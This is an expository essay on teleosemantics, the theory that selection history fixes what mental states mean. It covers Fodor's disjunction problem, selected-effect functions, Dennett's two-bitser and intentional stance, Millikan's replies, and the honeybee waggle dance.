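# Teleosemantics: how selection history could fix what mental states mean and aim at

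## The problem of mental content and the appeal to history

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how mental states come to be about things. Its defenders hold that what a belief, perception or desire is about depends at least partly on biological functions or similar ones. Most also hold that functions come from history. On this view, a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, and a brain state is about water or a predator because of something comparable in its past.

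The approach took shape in the mid-1980s. Larry Wright had argued in the 1970s that saying what an organ is for explains why it is there. Ruth Millikan, in her book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and David Papineau, in *Representation and Explanation* (1984), applied that idea to beliefs and other mental states. Fred Dretske followed in 1986 with a version that starts from natural signs. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, describes the aim as showing how the inner states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact".

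### Content, and why error matters

Someone in a kitchen believes that there is milk in the fridge and wants a cup of tea. Her belief is true if there is milk in the fridge and false if there isn't. Her desire is satisfied if she gets the tea. Philosophers call what a mental state is about, or what would make it true, accurate or satisfied, its content. The belief has descriptive content because it presents things as being a certain way, while the desire has directive content because it aims at bringing something about.

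It seems odd that a thought can be about Saturn's moons when it is physically an arrangement of neurons more than a billion kilometres from Saturn. A printed sentence is about its subject because readers understand it that way. But understanding a sentence involves having certain thoughts, and Papineau argues in *Teleosemantics* (2016) that if those thoughts mean what they do only because further thoughts interpret them, the explanation never ends. Some states must therefore have meaning in their own right. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), Jerry Fodor held that an explanation of such meaning must at least provide a statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains no words such as "means", "refers" or "believes".

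The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two questions for a theory of mental content. The first is what makes a state a representation at all. Stomach acid has causes and effects but isn't about any of them, whereas a thought about a cat is about something, and a theory should explain this difference. The second is why a representation has one content rather than another, for example why a thought is about a cat when a furry animal and a certain pattern of light were also present. Most of the literature addresses the second question, but a theory that answered only that one would be incomplete.

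The usual test of a theory of mental content is whether it can explain error. A state counts as a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on the rest, so a state that could never be false is not that belief. The test is harder to pass than it looks, because the content must stay the same while the world varies, even when the two don't match. Philosophers call such a mismatch misrepresentation.

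### Why a state cannot just mean whatever causes it

Fodor knew of only two kinds of naturalistic theory of representation, one based on resemblance and the other on causation, and he thought the resemblance theory was certainly wrong. Resemblance is symmetric, so if a portrait represents its sitter by resembling her, she also represents the portrait. Resemblance also doesn't explain why the thought "this tiger" picks out only one tiger, since many others may closely resemble that one. Causation does better on both counts, because if this tiger left these prints, the prints did not produce the tiger and no other tiger left them.

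According to the crude causal theory, a mental state means that an F is present if and only if its cause is always the presence of an F. Suppose that Joan looks out at dusk, sees a small fox crossing the lawn, and thinks that there is a cat in the garden. Intuitively, she is mistaken. But because a small fox has caused her state, the theory implies that the state means something like "a cat or a small fox" rather than "cat", which makes her thought true. Every other apparent mistake would widen the content in the same way, so the thought could never be false. Fodor named this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a disjunction of the state's causes.

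Fodor argued in 1984 that only what actually happens can cause anything. So if a state's truth condition is its cause, the state is true whenever it occurs. Counting only *reliable* causes does not help, because people can be reliably wrong, as Robert Cummins points out in the chapter *Covariance II*. If someone takes every shrew for a mouse, shrews set off their "mouse" thought as dependably as mice do.

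One repair is to count only the causes that operate in ideal conditions, such as good light, a clear view and an alert observer. But the ideal conditions can't simply be defined as "the ones in which Joan gets it right", and Cummins doubts that anyone can specify them in naturalistic terms. Fodor preferred a subtler repair, based on the idea that foxes set off Joan's thought only because cats do. If the link between cats and the thought were broken, the link with foxes would break too. But if the link with foxes were broken, say by teaching her to tell the animals apart, the link with cats would survive. On Fodor's view, this dependence makes the thought about cats. Cummins objects that the asymmetry appears only if one imagines the two breaks differently. To break the link with cats, one supposes that catlike looks no longer trigger the thought. To break the link with foxes, one supposes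 that foxes no longer look like cats. If one instead supposed that *cats* no longer looked catlike, foxes would still trigger the thought. Cummins admits that he has no decisive rebuttal to a defender who simply lays down separate rules for the two cases, but he finds it hard to believe that such an arrangement explains what a thought is about.

Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, takes up an observation by Karen Neander that bears on all these repairs. Naturalistic theories of content, including Fodor's, seem to rely eventually on some notion of proper, normal or optimal functioning. If so, we may as well ask directly what proper functioning is.

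### Interpretation or function

Interpretationism avoids the disjunction problem differently. On this view, having a belief or goal consists in the success of an interpretation or prediction that attributes it, and a state's content is whatever the best overall interpretation assigns. Suppose Joan calls "puss, puss" and is baffled when the animal barks. Her behaviour makes most sense if she mistakenly believed the animal was a cat, so the view allows for error. Daniel Dennett, its best-known defender, called predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". He held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense, even if nobody is actually making the predictions. The view still limits which interpretations are correct. In a passage from "True Believers", which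 appears in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett argues that talk of belief and desire picks out real patterns in human affairs, and that an observer who lacked such talk would find the success of everyday predictions about people miraculous.

Teleosemantics ties content to function instead. If the state in Joan's head has a function that links it to cats, it is about cats however often foxes trigger it, because what triggers a state on a given occasion is separate from what the state is for. On the standard versions, the function depends on the past and would be the same even if interpreting Joan had never been useful to anyone. Papineau presented the view in 1984 as an alternative to both rivals, holding that neither simple causal facts nor the social usefulness of interpreting people could account for what mental states mean.

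The two views will often agree about Joan, but they differ over what makes the verdict correct. They therefore also differ over cases in which a creature's history supports one interpretation but a different one is most useful.

### Functions as selected effects

The teleosemantic answer depends on the notion of function, which is usually explained by the selected-effect theory. In an influential formulation, Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines the function of an item in an organism as whatever earlier items of the same type did that both helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce and led natural selection to favour the genes behind the item. Neander measures this help by inclusive fitness, which also counts help given to the reproduction of relatives. Millikan calls such a function a "proper function".

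Ancestral hearts pumped blood and made a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, which is why the genes for building such hearts are still around. The noise may now be useful to a doctor with a stethoscope, but it did nothing to keep hearts in existence, so making it is not a function of the heart. Similarly, Griffiths notes in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (1993) that the liver's capacity to store glycogen helps explain why animals have livers, while its capacity to house liver flukes does not.

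Pumping has further effects. It circulates oxygen, which keeps the animal alive, which lets it breed. Papineau identifies the heart's specific function as the most immediate effect it is supposed to have as one component among others. If oxygen fails to circulate, the lungs may be at fault, and the heart may still be doing its job. He treats desires the same way. The specific job of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire has done that job even if a faulty stomach then makes the water useless.

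Explaining a trait by its effects seems puzzling at first, because the effects come after the trait. Garson's example is the zebra's stripes, which on the leading hypothesis deter biting flies. The future effects of a zebra's stripes cannot explain why it has them, but the effects of earlier zebras' stripes can, if deterring flies helped striped zebras outbreed plain ones.

Griffiths quotes Neander's definition in a wording that requires the favoured genes to have become more common, and he thinks this requirement is too strong. In a standard model from evolutionary game theory, "hawks" fight over food and "doves" posture and retreat. When hawks enter a population of doves, the doves decline but need not vanish, because they avoid injuries that hawks suffer. Because avoiding injury explains why there are still doves, Griffiths counts it as a function of their behaviour even though their share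 of the population fell. He therefore requires only that the effect help explain why the trait's frequency is above zero.

The theory's treatment of malfunction makes it attractive to anyone interested in error. A function of the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, is to secrete the hormone melatonin. If damage leaves Joe's gland unable to secrete any, secreting melatonin is still its function, because selection favoured glands of that type for secreting it. Millikan makes the same point in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) about a diseased heart that cannot pump. Having a function depends on history, while being able to perform it depends on present condition, so an item can have a function it cannot perform. If a function were just a present disposition, as some ahistorical theories hold, an item that lost the disposition would also lose the function, and so could not be failing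 to perform it.

Philosophers often describe functions and contents as "normative", which can mislead, because here the word means only that a thing can fail to perform its function. A tapeworm's hooks have the function of gripping the gut wall, but nobody concludes that they ought to grip it. Teleosemanticists need this weak sense because they hope to explain false belief in terms of unperformed function. They are content with it because deriving an "ought" from facts about ancestry would be a mistake of the kind David Hume warned against. A function can also go unperformed without any damage. Joan's eyes and brain may be in perfect order, and the poor light alone may explain her mistake about the cat.

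Functions also must not depend on anyone's interests or purposes if they are to explain what interests and purposes are. Garson calls this point trivial, and it applies to every version of teleosemantics, whatever theory of function that version uses.

### How far back to look, and what counts as selection

A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that its ancestors used for flying. If selection at any time in the past were enough to give a trait its function, flippers would still have the function of flight and would be malfunctioning in every penguin. Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed that only recent selection counts, including selection that merely maintains a trait by removing harmful mutations. Griffiths defines "recent" as a period long enough, given the mutation rate and population size, for a useless trait to have begun to degenerate, as the eyes of cave-dwelling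 animals do.

This gets penguins right but causes problems in other cases. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that a plainly useful trait may not have undergone any recent selection for what it does. There may have been no heritable variation for selection to work on, or selection may have kept the trait for a different reason. He cites researchers who disabled a gene called Syk in mice to study its role in immune cells. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene is also needed to build blood vessels. Selection may therefore be preserving Syk only for its role in building blood vessels. Biologists seldom have the data to rule out such possibilities, yet they assign functions with confidence. Schwartz instead requires that selection favoured the trait for a certain effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and that the trait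 has recently helped its bearers to survive and reproduce by having that effect.

A theory that bases content on functions must also make this choice. Two theorists could agree about every event in an animal's ancestry and still disagree about what its states represent, because they treat different stretches of that ancestry as relevant.

Natural selection can't be the only source of functions. It may account for some perceptual states, but thinking about carburettors didn't help our ancestors reproduce. Teleosemanticists have therefore looked for selection within lifetimes and within cultures. Papineau appealed to learning, Dretske to conditioning, and Millikan to the spread of cultural items. Griffiths describes a tool whose makers try various shapes over many generations. One shape is better balanced, so people copy it more, and it becomes the norm although nobody understands why it works.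 The function of the shape is to balance the tool. Garson describes an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more often than a softer one. The piercing cry persists because of that effect and so, in Garson's view, acquires the function of getting the father's attention.

A learned habit, however, does not leave offspring as a zebra does. Garson's generalised theory therefore allows an item to gain a function by *lasting* longer than its competitors because of what it does, even if it is never copied. Critics objected that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks that a rock's hardness has a function or that a crumbling rock is malfunctioning. Garson replied that selection takes place only within a population whose members affect one another's chances, which rocks on a beach do not. The critics then gave the example of rocks in a tumbler, which grind each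 other down, and Garson now accepts that the theory needs revision. Restricting functions to things that reproduce would not obviously solve the problem, since Mark Bedau has argued that even clay crystals can undergo a kind of natural selection.

Millikan's theory offers another way to cover novelties. A mechanism that selection has favoured for producing certain items can pass on a function to a new item it makes, even if nothing quite like that item has existed before. She calls the new item's function a derived function.

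If several processes can confer functions, those functions can conflict. Natural selection may give an antibody the function of attacking foreign particles, while selection within one person's body gives it the function of attacking that person's healthy tissue. Some philosophers count this against the generalised theory. Garson regards it as an interesting consequence, and adds that the traditional theory also allows such conflicts, because natural selection can favour a trait among individuals while working against it among groups.

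## A coin detector moved to Panama: do functions depend on an interpreter?

Dennett agrees with the teleosemanticists that what a state means depends on what it is for, but he doubts that history alone can determine what anything is for. His *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) makes the case with the example of a soft-drink machine.

An American company builds the machine with a device that checks coins. Dennett calls the device a "two-bitser", since "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a US quarter, the device normally goes into a physical state that he labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. But certain worthless metal slugs also put the device into state Q, and genuine quarters sometimes fail to. It seems natural to say that Q means "a quarter has arrived" and that the device is in error when a slug puts it into that state.

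Panama's quarter-balboa has a different design from the US quarter but the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition, so the two-bitser can't tell them apart, though a person easily can. Suppose someone installs the device, with its insides unchanged, in a drinks machine in Panama, where customers pay in quarter-balboas. Entering Q for a quarter-balboa, which was a mistake in the US, is now correct, and entering it for a US quarter is now a mistake. Ordinary slugs cause errors in both countries.

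On Dennett's view, the verdicts change because people now want something different from the machine. Without the purposes of its designers, owners and users, the disjunction problem returns, because one could just as well call it a detector of quarters-or-slugs. Dennett grants that it is reasonable to call the device a quarter detector, since it exists only because somebody wanted to detect quarters. But its origin doesn't determine which coins it should reject now that a Panamanian bar owner is using it. A defender of selected effects could reply that the owner's decision to install the device was also a kind of selection, and a more recent one.

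### From vending machines to people

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", a term that covers far more than intending to do things. In *Minds and Machines*, an interview in Philosophy Now, Dennett gives as examples a map of Dublin, which is about the city's streets, and *War and Peace*, which is partly about Napoleon. To many people, the intentionality of maps and books seems "derived" from the minds of those who make and use them, whereas a thought seems to have "original" intentionality, which does not come from anyone.

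Dennett's essay argues that human thoughts, like the two-bitser's states, have only derived intentionality, so the machine can't be dismissed on that ground as irrelevant to minds. He imagines a robot that someone has built to keep their body safe through centuries of hibernation. The robot has to perceive, plan and adapt without help, yet Dennett holds that its states still owe their meaning to what the builder wanted it for. He then points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins had already described people in much the same way, as "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve their genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

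The last part of the argument concerns the purposes of natural selection, which Dennett likes to call "Mother Nature". Selection left no record of purposes, so anyone who asks what an organ is for has to interpret it by looking for a good reason for it to be the way it is. Often only one interpretation is any good, but when two are equally good, Dennett holds that no further fact makes one of them correct. If no fact settles what a brain state is for, then its meaning is unsettled too.

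Dennett illustrates such a tie with an imaginary tribe that uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have encountered so far is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another hydrocarbon gas, and they call it glug. They are mistaken if the word means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Neither their past behaviour nor the laws of chemistry favour one reading over the other, and Dennett sees no deeper fact that could.

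Dennett was surprised that so many philosophers balked at the comparison with survival machines. In *Postscript, 1994*, he insists that the biology behind it is uncontroversial. But one can accept the biology and still reject the conclusion. Foss (1994), in *On the evolution of intentionality as seen from the intentional stance*, agrees that evolution produced our capacity for thought and language, but asks what is gained by treating evolution as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett had called only our genes "Unmeant Meaners", things whose meaning nothing else gave them. Foss argues that people are Unmeant Meaners too, and in doing so defends several philosophers, including Fodor and Dretske, whom Dennett had dismissed for assuming that our mental states have their meaning intrinsically.

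According to teleosemantics, the content of a thought depends on more than what is in the head now, so it isn't intrinsic. But it also isn't derived from the content of something else, as a map's is. Selection can give a thought content without meaning anything itself, just as it can give a heart the function of circulating blood even though no one intended it to have one.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, raises a different difficulty. Nobody would say that a shirt's whiteness derives from its owner's success in not spilling coffee on it, even though that success partly explains why the shirt is white. So Dennett needs selection to be enough to explain what our minds are supposed to do, as a designer's plan is enough to explain what a corkscrew is for, and not merely to help explain our intentionality. But the designer made the corkscrew itself,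 or at least others of its type, whereas selection acted on the hearts of one's ancestors. Their history gives a function to a present heart only if the hearts are all of one type, and Nanay finds no satisfactory way to say when they are. Shape can't settle it, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Shared function would make the explanation circular. Shared ancestry would put an eagle's wing in the same type as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. One could count only recent ancestors, but Nanay thinks that "recent" would have to mean "since selection last changed what the limb is for", which would make the explanation depend on function again.

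This objection is at least as serious for Millikan as for Dennett, since she too relies on what earlier items of a type did. Griffiths's definition of "recent" may avoid the circularity, because it depends on mutation rates and population size rather than on what the limb is for.

### Prediction as the test

Dennett judges an interpretation by whether it predicts successfully. *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways of predicting, illustrated with a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one predicts its next move by tracing electrical energy through its circuits. This would work in principle, but there are hopelessly many variables. People mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer won't respond because nobody has plugged it in. From the design stance, one assumes that the computer will do what its program is supposed to make it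 do. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, and works out what such a player would do next.

*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains how Dennett answers the objection that one could say a lectern stays where it is because it wants to. The intentional stance must not only predict behaviour reliably but also be *needed* to do so, and physics predicts the lectern's behaviour just as well. In *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, von Bülow (2014) makes a similar point about an oxygen atom that "wants" to complete its electron shell. This way of talking might help a student picture what the atom does, but someone who sticks to chemistry misses almost nothing.

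Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, applies the method to natural selection. A biologist who wonders why a certain bird lays four eggs assumes at first that there is a good reason. She then works out what would have to be true about food, energy and survival for three eggs to be too few and five too many. Archaeologists reasoned similarly about the Antikythera mechanism, an assembly of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Dennett says it was almost certainly a model of planetary motion, and his proof is that it would have been a good one.

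Dennett gives an object's history no special authority in determining its function. If someone uses an obsolete mainframe computer as an anchor, its inventors' intentions don't make it any less of an anchor. He sees an inventor as just another user, who happens to know more than most about the device. He thinks evolution is similar. Even when scientists can discover how a feature evolved, the historical facts may not settle the reason for its design.

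It therefore matters whether one can take the design stance without first taking the intentional stance towards a designer. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) show that one can formulate Dennett's design stance either way. If saying what something is for always involves attributing intentions to its designer, then any indeterminacy in interpreting those intentions carries over to functions. Millikan denies that functions inherit this indeterminacy.

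### Why Millikan puts design first

Dennett considers the intentional stance more basic than the design stance because we use it to interpret designs, both human and natural. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan argues that the design stance is more basic. She begins by noting that the idea of predicting from design is ambiguous. Someone who recognises a smoke alarm can predict that it will sound in smoke without knowing what is inside it. But knowing that a chess computer was built to win isn't enough to bet that it will; one would also want to know something about how it is supposed to play. Millikan counts both kinds of prediction as uses of the design stance because both start from what a thing is *supposed* to do, whether in outline or in detail. A clothes dryer's circuit diagram also shows how the dryer is supposed to work, which is why it is useful when the dryer breaks down.

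Dennett defines the intentional stance only in terms of how a system is now disposed to behave, without reference to the mechanisms inside it or where they came from. Roughly, a system qualifies if it responds to many kinds of situations in many different ways that serve its interests and take account of the wider context. According to Millikan, tortoises don't qualify because they handle most situations in the same few ways, even though growing a shell and hiding in it has served them extremely well.

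Millikan finds two things odd about predictions of this kind. One is that they don't seem to explain anything. If all the boys in a room were born on weekdays and Johnny is one of them, then Johnny was born on a weekday, but this doesn't explain why he was. Similarly, if all we know is that a creature's behaviour fits a rational pattern, we can infer that its next action will fit too, but we haven't explained the action.

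The other is that it is unclear why we should trust the prediction. Suppose most of a sheet of paper is covered, and the ink marks on the visible corner resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We could reasonably expect the rest of the sheet to resemble the rest of Stockholm if somebody had drawn a map, but not if somebody had spilled the ink. The behaviour we have observed in any creature is likewise a tiny part of the whole rational pattern. There must be many more ways of looking rational for a while than of being rational, and most of them would fail in slightly different circumstances.

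According to Millikan, we can extend the pattern only because we implicitly assume a history. We take sensible behaviour as evidence that natural selection, or something that selection produced, shaped the creature to behave sensibly, so we expect more of it. The history also supplies the missing explanation. So the intentional stance relies on the design stance, even for people who have never thought about evolution.

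Millikan then concludes that rationality is something that selection has favoured as such, and not merely a present disposition. This further conclusion seems less secure. If we knew that a creature had become rational by pure accident, we might have no good reason to expect its rationality to last, but it wouldn't follow that the creature wasn't rational. Millikan supports her conclusion with an analogy borrowed from Dennett. Physicists don't worry about whether to call something a magnet if it attracts iron without having its molecules aligned in the usual way, because their theory implies that there is no such thing. She thinks accidental rationality deserves the same response, although the imagined case of Swampman challenges this view.

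### Lost evidence and missing facts

If content depends on what selection favoured, then content is only as definite as the facts about selection. Dennett mentions the fins of the stegosaurus, which might have been for defence or for regulating heat. Millikan replies to such examples that indeterminate evidence about history doesn't make the history itself indeterminate. The fins either helped in fights or didn't, even if we could never learn from fossils how they helped.

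The American philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson gave a different argument for indeterminacy. They held that one can't assign meanings or beliefs one at a time. If Joan leaves the house with an umbrella, she may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe that it will be sunny and want some shade. An interpreter who changes the belief has to change the desire as well, and both changes may require others elsewhere. Two complete interpretations could differ throughout and still fit everything she does. Philosophers call this kind of indeterminacy holistic because, on their view, the content of each state depends on the contents of the others, so any indeterminacy is liable to affect the whole system.

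Millikan argues that it can't arise in natural selection, because selection involves nothing like beliefs or inference. Saying that Nature wanted an animal to see, and believed that a lens of a certain shape would do the job, is only a roundabout way of saying that lenses of that shape helped animals to see. The content of this supposed belief doesn't depend on any other beliefs, so an interpreter can't make compensating changes.

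Von Bülow reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether Mother Nature could ever be wrong. Lightning might happen to kill the few keen-eyed members of a population, so that poor eyesight spread for a while. But such bad luck is extremely unlikely to persist in large numbers over many generations. In the long run selection favours what helps, so attributing "beliefs" to Mother Nature adds nothing to the explanation. He proposes a simpler "selection stance", which treats a process only as persistently filtering its products for some quality.

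Millikan also considers the possibility that selection is free of holism while people are not. Perhaps we can guess what someone thinks only by forming a hypothesis about a large part of her mind at once. That would be a fact about how we find out what she thinks, and her thoughts could still have definite contents. Dennett had also stressed that many different inner mechanisms could produce the same intelligent behaviour. Millikan answers that a definite mechanism may still produce the behaviour of each particular animal. Selection is sensitive only to whether an animal leaves descendants, yet it has reliably produced inner organs that work on definite principles, and she sees no reason to expect less of the parts that represent things.

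Millikan accepts several kinds of indeterminacy, all of them local. Selection can pull one trait in two directions. The peacock's tail is supposedly an awkward compromise between flying and attracting a mate. A neural response might likewise be a compromise between tracking two slightly different things an animal needs to know about, which would make its content equivocal. Selection can also alternate, favouring one form of a trait in an ice age and another in the warm period that follows. And there may be no principled way to decide how abstractly to describe what makes a state useful. Millikan thinks a frog's signal doesn't mean "shadow on the retina", but she leaves it vague whether it concerns a fly, food or certain proteins.

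Indeterminacy can also arise when a mechanism that works well enough has to operate outside the conditions it evolved for. A stereoscope shows each eye a different picture. The viewer seems to see a single object, but there is no definite answer to which picture she sees. Something similar happens to the philosopher Saul Kripke's character Pierre, who contradicts himself because he thinks about London in two ways without realising that it is one city. Dennett had taken Pierre to show that nobody can always say which beliefs a person has. Millikan agrees that Pierre's state is hard to describe neatly, but she attributes this to a failure in his ability to keep track of one city, which doesn't make his other thoughts indeterminate.

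For this reason she doesn't think that realists about beliefs have to find a definite content in every confused mind. They can say that some states that influence behaviour have no content and that others have no determinate content. She thinks realists only have to hold that there is a definite fact about which states are which. But even this may be too strong if functions can be vague, as she allows, because there may then be no sharp boundary between the states that have determinate contents and those that don't.

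### How much does "selected for" settle?

Both philosophers rely on Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a feature and selection *for* it. With hearts, there was selection of thumping but selection only for pumping. Dennett agrees that talk of biological functions would collapse without this distinction, but he denies that one can draw it without interpretation. Ringen, another of his critics, had argued that biologists can establish what a trait was selected for without treating evolution as if it had intentions. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett replied that identifying actual cases of selection-for is always difficult in practice, and that biologists deal with this difficulty by using idealised, sense-making talk, just as psychologists do.

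This argument is plausible as a claim about what biologists must do, but Millikan's distinction between evidence and fact counts against it as a claim about functions. The same objection applies to one of Dennett's thought experiments, in which Martian biologists receive a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and have to work out which of them human breeders have shaped. They might well get it wrong, since the swallow's fondness for nesting in buildings could make it look like a pet. But whether breeders intervened in an animal's ancestry doesn't depend on what the Martians conclude.

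The glug example is more troublesome because it doesn't depend on lost evidence. Even a complete record of the tribe's past would contain only encounters with methane, all of which were also encounters with a gaseous hydrocarbon. Pumping is the heart's function, rather than thumping, because only pumping helps animals survive, but nothing in the story similarly settles whether "glug" means methane or gaseous hydrocarbon. Millikan's remarks about the frog suggest that she would have to allow some vagueness here too.

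Millikan notices that Dennett sometimes says there *may* be no deeper facts about what people mean, and sometimes that there are none. Her theory is compatible with the first claim. The second would require ties like the one over "glug" to occur everywhere, and a few well-chosen examples can't show that. Even the "glug" tie is only between methane and hydrocarbons, so it is still a fact that the tribe wasn't talking about the moon.

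Interpretation does enter biology in another way. Some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing, which draws predators away from their chicks. We can't explain what selection favoured this display for without mentioning that it deceives predators, which requires saying something about what they take to be true. Von Bülow, who wants to keep the intentional stance away from natural selection, accepts that we still need it for the animals whose advantages we are comparing. A teleosemanticist would then have to explain the predator's states by the predator's own history. That isn't obviously circular, but it means we can't always identify a signal's function without already knowing something about content.

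### Error without a history

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, doubts that content needs support from evolution at all. He points out that what counts as an error for the two-bitser depends on what its current owners want, whereas evolutionary facts concern an animal's origins. So the machine can acquire a new standard of error halfway through its working life, but nothing in an animal's evolutionary past could cause such a change. Bennett also thinks the machine is far too simple to support a conclusion about minds. If its behaviour gives us no basis for distinguishing errors from successes, we can say that it doesn't make errors.

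For more complicated creatures, Bennett thinks present behaviour is enough. He imagines an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes catches a bit of bark blown past by the wind. We can look at what else the animal does to decide whether it mistook the bark for a fly or correctly thought it was catching something small and dark. If it has other ways of catching flies, and ignores every other opportunity to eat bark, that is a reason to say it wants flies and was mistaken about the bark. This reasoning doesn't depend on the animal's ancestry, and people were attributing false beliefs to one another long before anyone had thought of natural selection.

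Dennett replied that he had made the machine simple on purpose. He wanted a case where everyone would agree that only the users' purposes make something an error, so that his opponents would have to show how more complicated cases differ. He didn't think Bennett had shown this.

Bennett nevertheless gives history a role close to the one Millikan gives it. An animal that has run, swum and climbed to get food may now have to dig for it. We can expect it to dig only if something connects these behaviours. Evolution could connect them, because the animal's ancestors passed on a set of mechanisms that survived by getting food. Learning could also connect them, because an animal that wants food and can learn from experience how to get it may well have learned to dig. Dennett agreed, and said he couldn't yet see how this differed from his own view. So all three accept that it is reasonable to rely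 on the intentional stance because of a history of evolution or learning. But Bennett uses history only after we have decided what the animal believes, as a reason to expect that the attribution will keep working. Millikan needs the stronger claim that history makes the attribution correct.

### The computer that brings its queen out early

Another of Dennett's examples shows the difference. A chess computer regularly brings its queen out early. Its program contains no instruction to do so, but an opponent who assumes that it "thinks it should get its queen out early" will predict its play successfully. On Dennett's view, we can correctly say that the computer thinks this.

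Millikan says the answer depends on how the habit relates to the computer's design. If bringing the queen out early follows logically from the way the computer is supposed to play, then its design includes doing so, even though nobody chose that feature separately. She compares this to the human digestive system, whose design covers chips and chocolate mousse although selection never favoured digesting either in particular. But if the habit is merely a causal by-product of the design, it doesn't reveal anything that the computer "thinks".

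Her examples of by-products involve two men, William and James. William always insults the people he wants to impress, by belittling their achievements and praising his own. James wins people over by admiring their children and pets, because he sincerely adores children and animals. Anyone who knows them can predict these effects, but William isn't trying to insult anyone, and James isn't trying to charm the parents. We also regularly flatten the carpets we walk on, without wanting to. So an effect can be entirely predictable without being part of the content of anyone's desires.

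This distinction is harder to apply to the computer than to William. When a program runs correctly, every move it makes follows from its instructions and the position on the board, so in one sense all its habits are logical results of its design. Millikan presumably counts only what follows from how the designers intended it to play, which may be much less than what follows from the code they wrote. If so, an opponent couldn't tell from the computer's games alone, however many they saw, whether it "thinks" the queen should come out early.

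Dennett can also account for William. He attributes whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of a person's behaviour as a whole, so he doesn't have to treat every useful prediction as revealing a desire. William's behaviour, including his dismay when people take offence, makes better sense if he wants to be admired. The computer offers much less behaviour to go on. If treating the early queen as its policy works as well as treating it as a side effect of how it weighs positions, Dennett will say there is no fact about which it is, while Millikan will say there may well be one, in how the program came to be written.

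## The honeybee dance: Millikan's account

Millikan often uses the honeybee's waggle dance as an example of how history can fix content. Few people would say that a bee intends to inform anyone, yet its dance can be right or wrong about where nectar is. Millikan tries to explain this without crediting bees with thoughts.

A forager that has found good flowers more than about a hundred metres away flies home and dances on the vertical comb. She runs fairly straight while waggling her body, circles back without waggling, and runs again. According to *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance*, the angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the sun's compass direction and the food's direction, and the run lasts longer the farther away the food is. Bees that have followed her closely may then fly out to the same flowers. Karl von Frisch won a Nobel Prize for working out this code.

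### The dancer and her followers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this theory, every representation has a producer, whose function is to make it, and one or more consumers, whose function is to respond to it in certain ways. In the honeybee dance, the mechanisms in the forager that turn a remembered flight into a dance are the producer, and the mechanisms in her followers that turn the dance into a flight are the consumers. A producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. In a frog, the visual system produces signals and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes them.

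Millikan sometimes calls the consumer an "interpreter". As Artiga points out in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, an interpreter in this sense is only a system that takes the representation as input and has the function of doing something as a result. A bee that follows the dance doesn't have to know what it means. This is how the theory avoids Papineau's regress of interpretations.

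Selection shaped dancers and followers together. A forager's dance would have brought in no extra food if her nestmates had ignored it, and followers would have wasted flights if they had trusted random dances. Each side could perform its function only because the other usually did its part when it mattered. Worker bees rarely breed, so the benefit reached later generations through the colony. Well-fed colonies raised more of the workers' relatives, who carried the same genes.

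### Normal conditions

The function of the followers' mechanisms is to get food for the hive. To find the content of a dance, Millikan asks how these mechanisms did this on the past occasions that explain why bees still have them. She calls the answer a Normal explanation, and the conditions it must mention are the Normal conditions. Ancestral followers flew in a direction and for a distance that depended on the dance, and this brought in food because there was nectar at the place that corresponded to the dance. So the content of a dance is that there is nectar at the corresponding place, and the dance is true when the nectar is there.

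Millikan capitalizes "Normal" to signal that Normal conditions needn't be common. Most sperm never meet an egg, but meeting one is a Normal condition for a sperm to perform its function, because every sperm that performed it met one. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. The rare successes still explain why animals have the reflex.

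Suppose that in a dry summer nine dances out of ten lead to withered flowers. A theory on which a signal means whatever usually accompanies it would make these dances mean "withered flowers", or perhaps "flowers of some kind". On Millikan's theory they still mean nectar, since trips to withered flowers did nothing to help the dance persist. In a real case, vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and young ones give the eagle call for many harmless birds, though they improve with age. Withrington notes in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that Millikan's theory can count these calls as mistakes, however common they are, because taking cover from eagles is what made responding to the call worthwhile.

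Bees that successfully followed dances needed oxygen and constant gravity as well as nectar, so one might worry that every dance also means that there is enough oxygen in the air. Millikan's early answer appeals to the *least detailed* Normal explanation, which mentions only what it must and leaves background conditions to more detailed explanations. But it isn't always clear which conditions this removes. Artiga, following Millikan, includes the oxygen supply even in the least detailed explanation of how a heart circulates blood.

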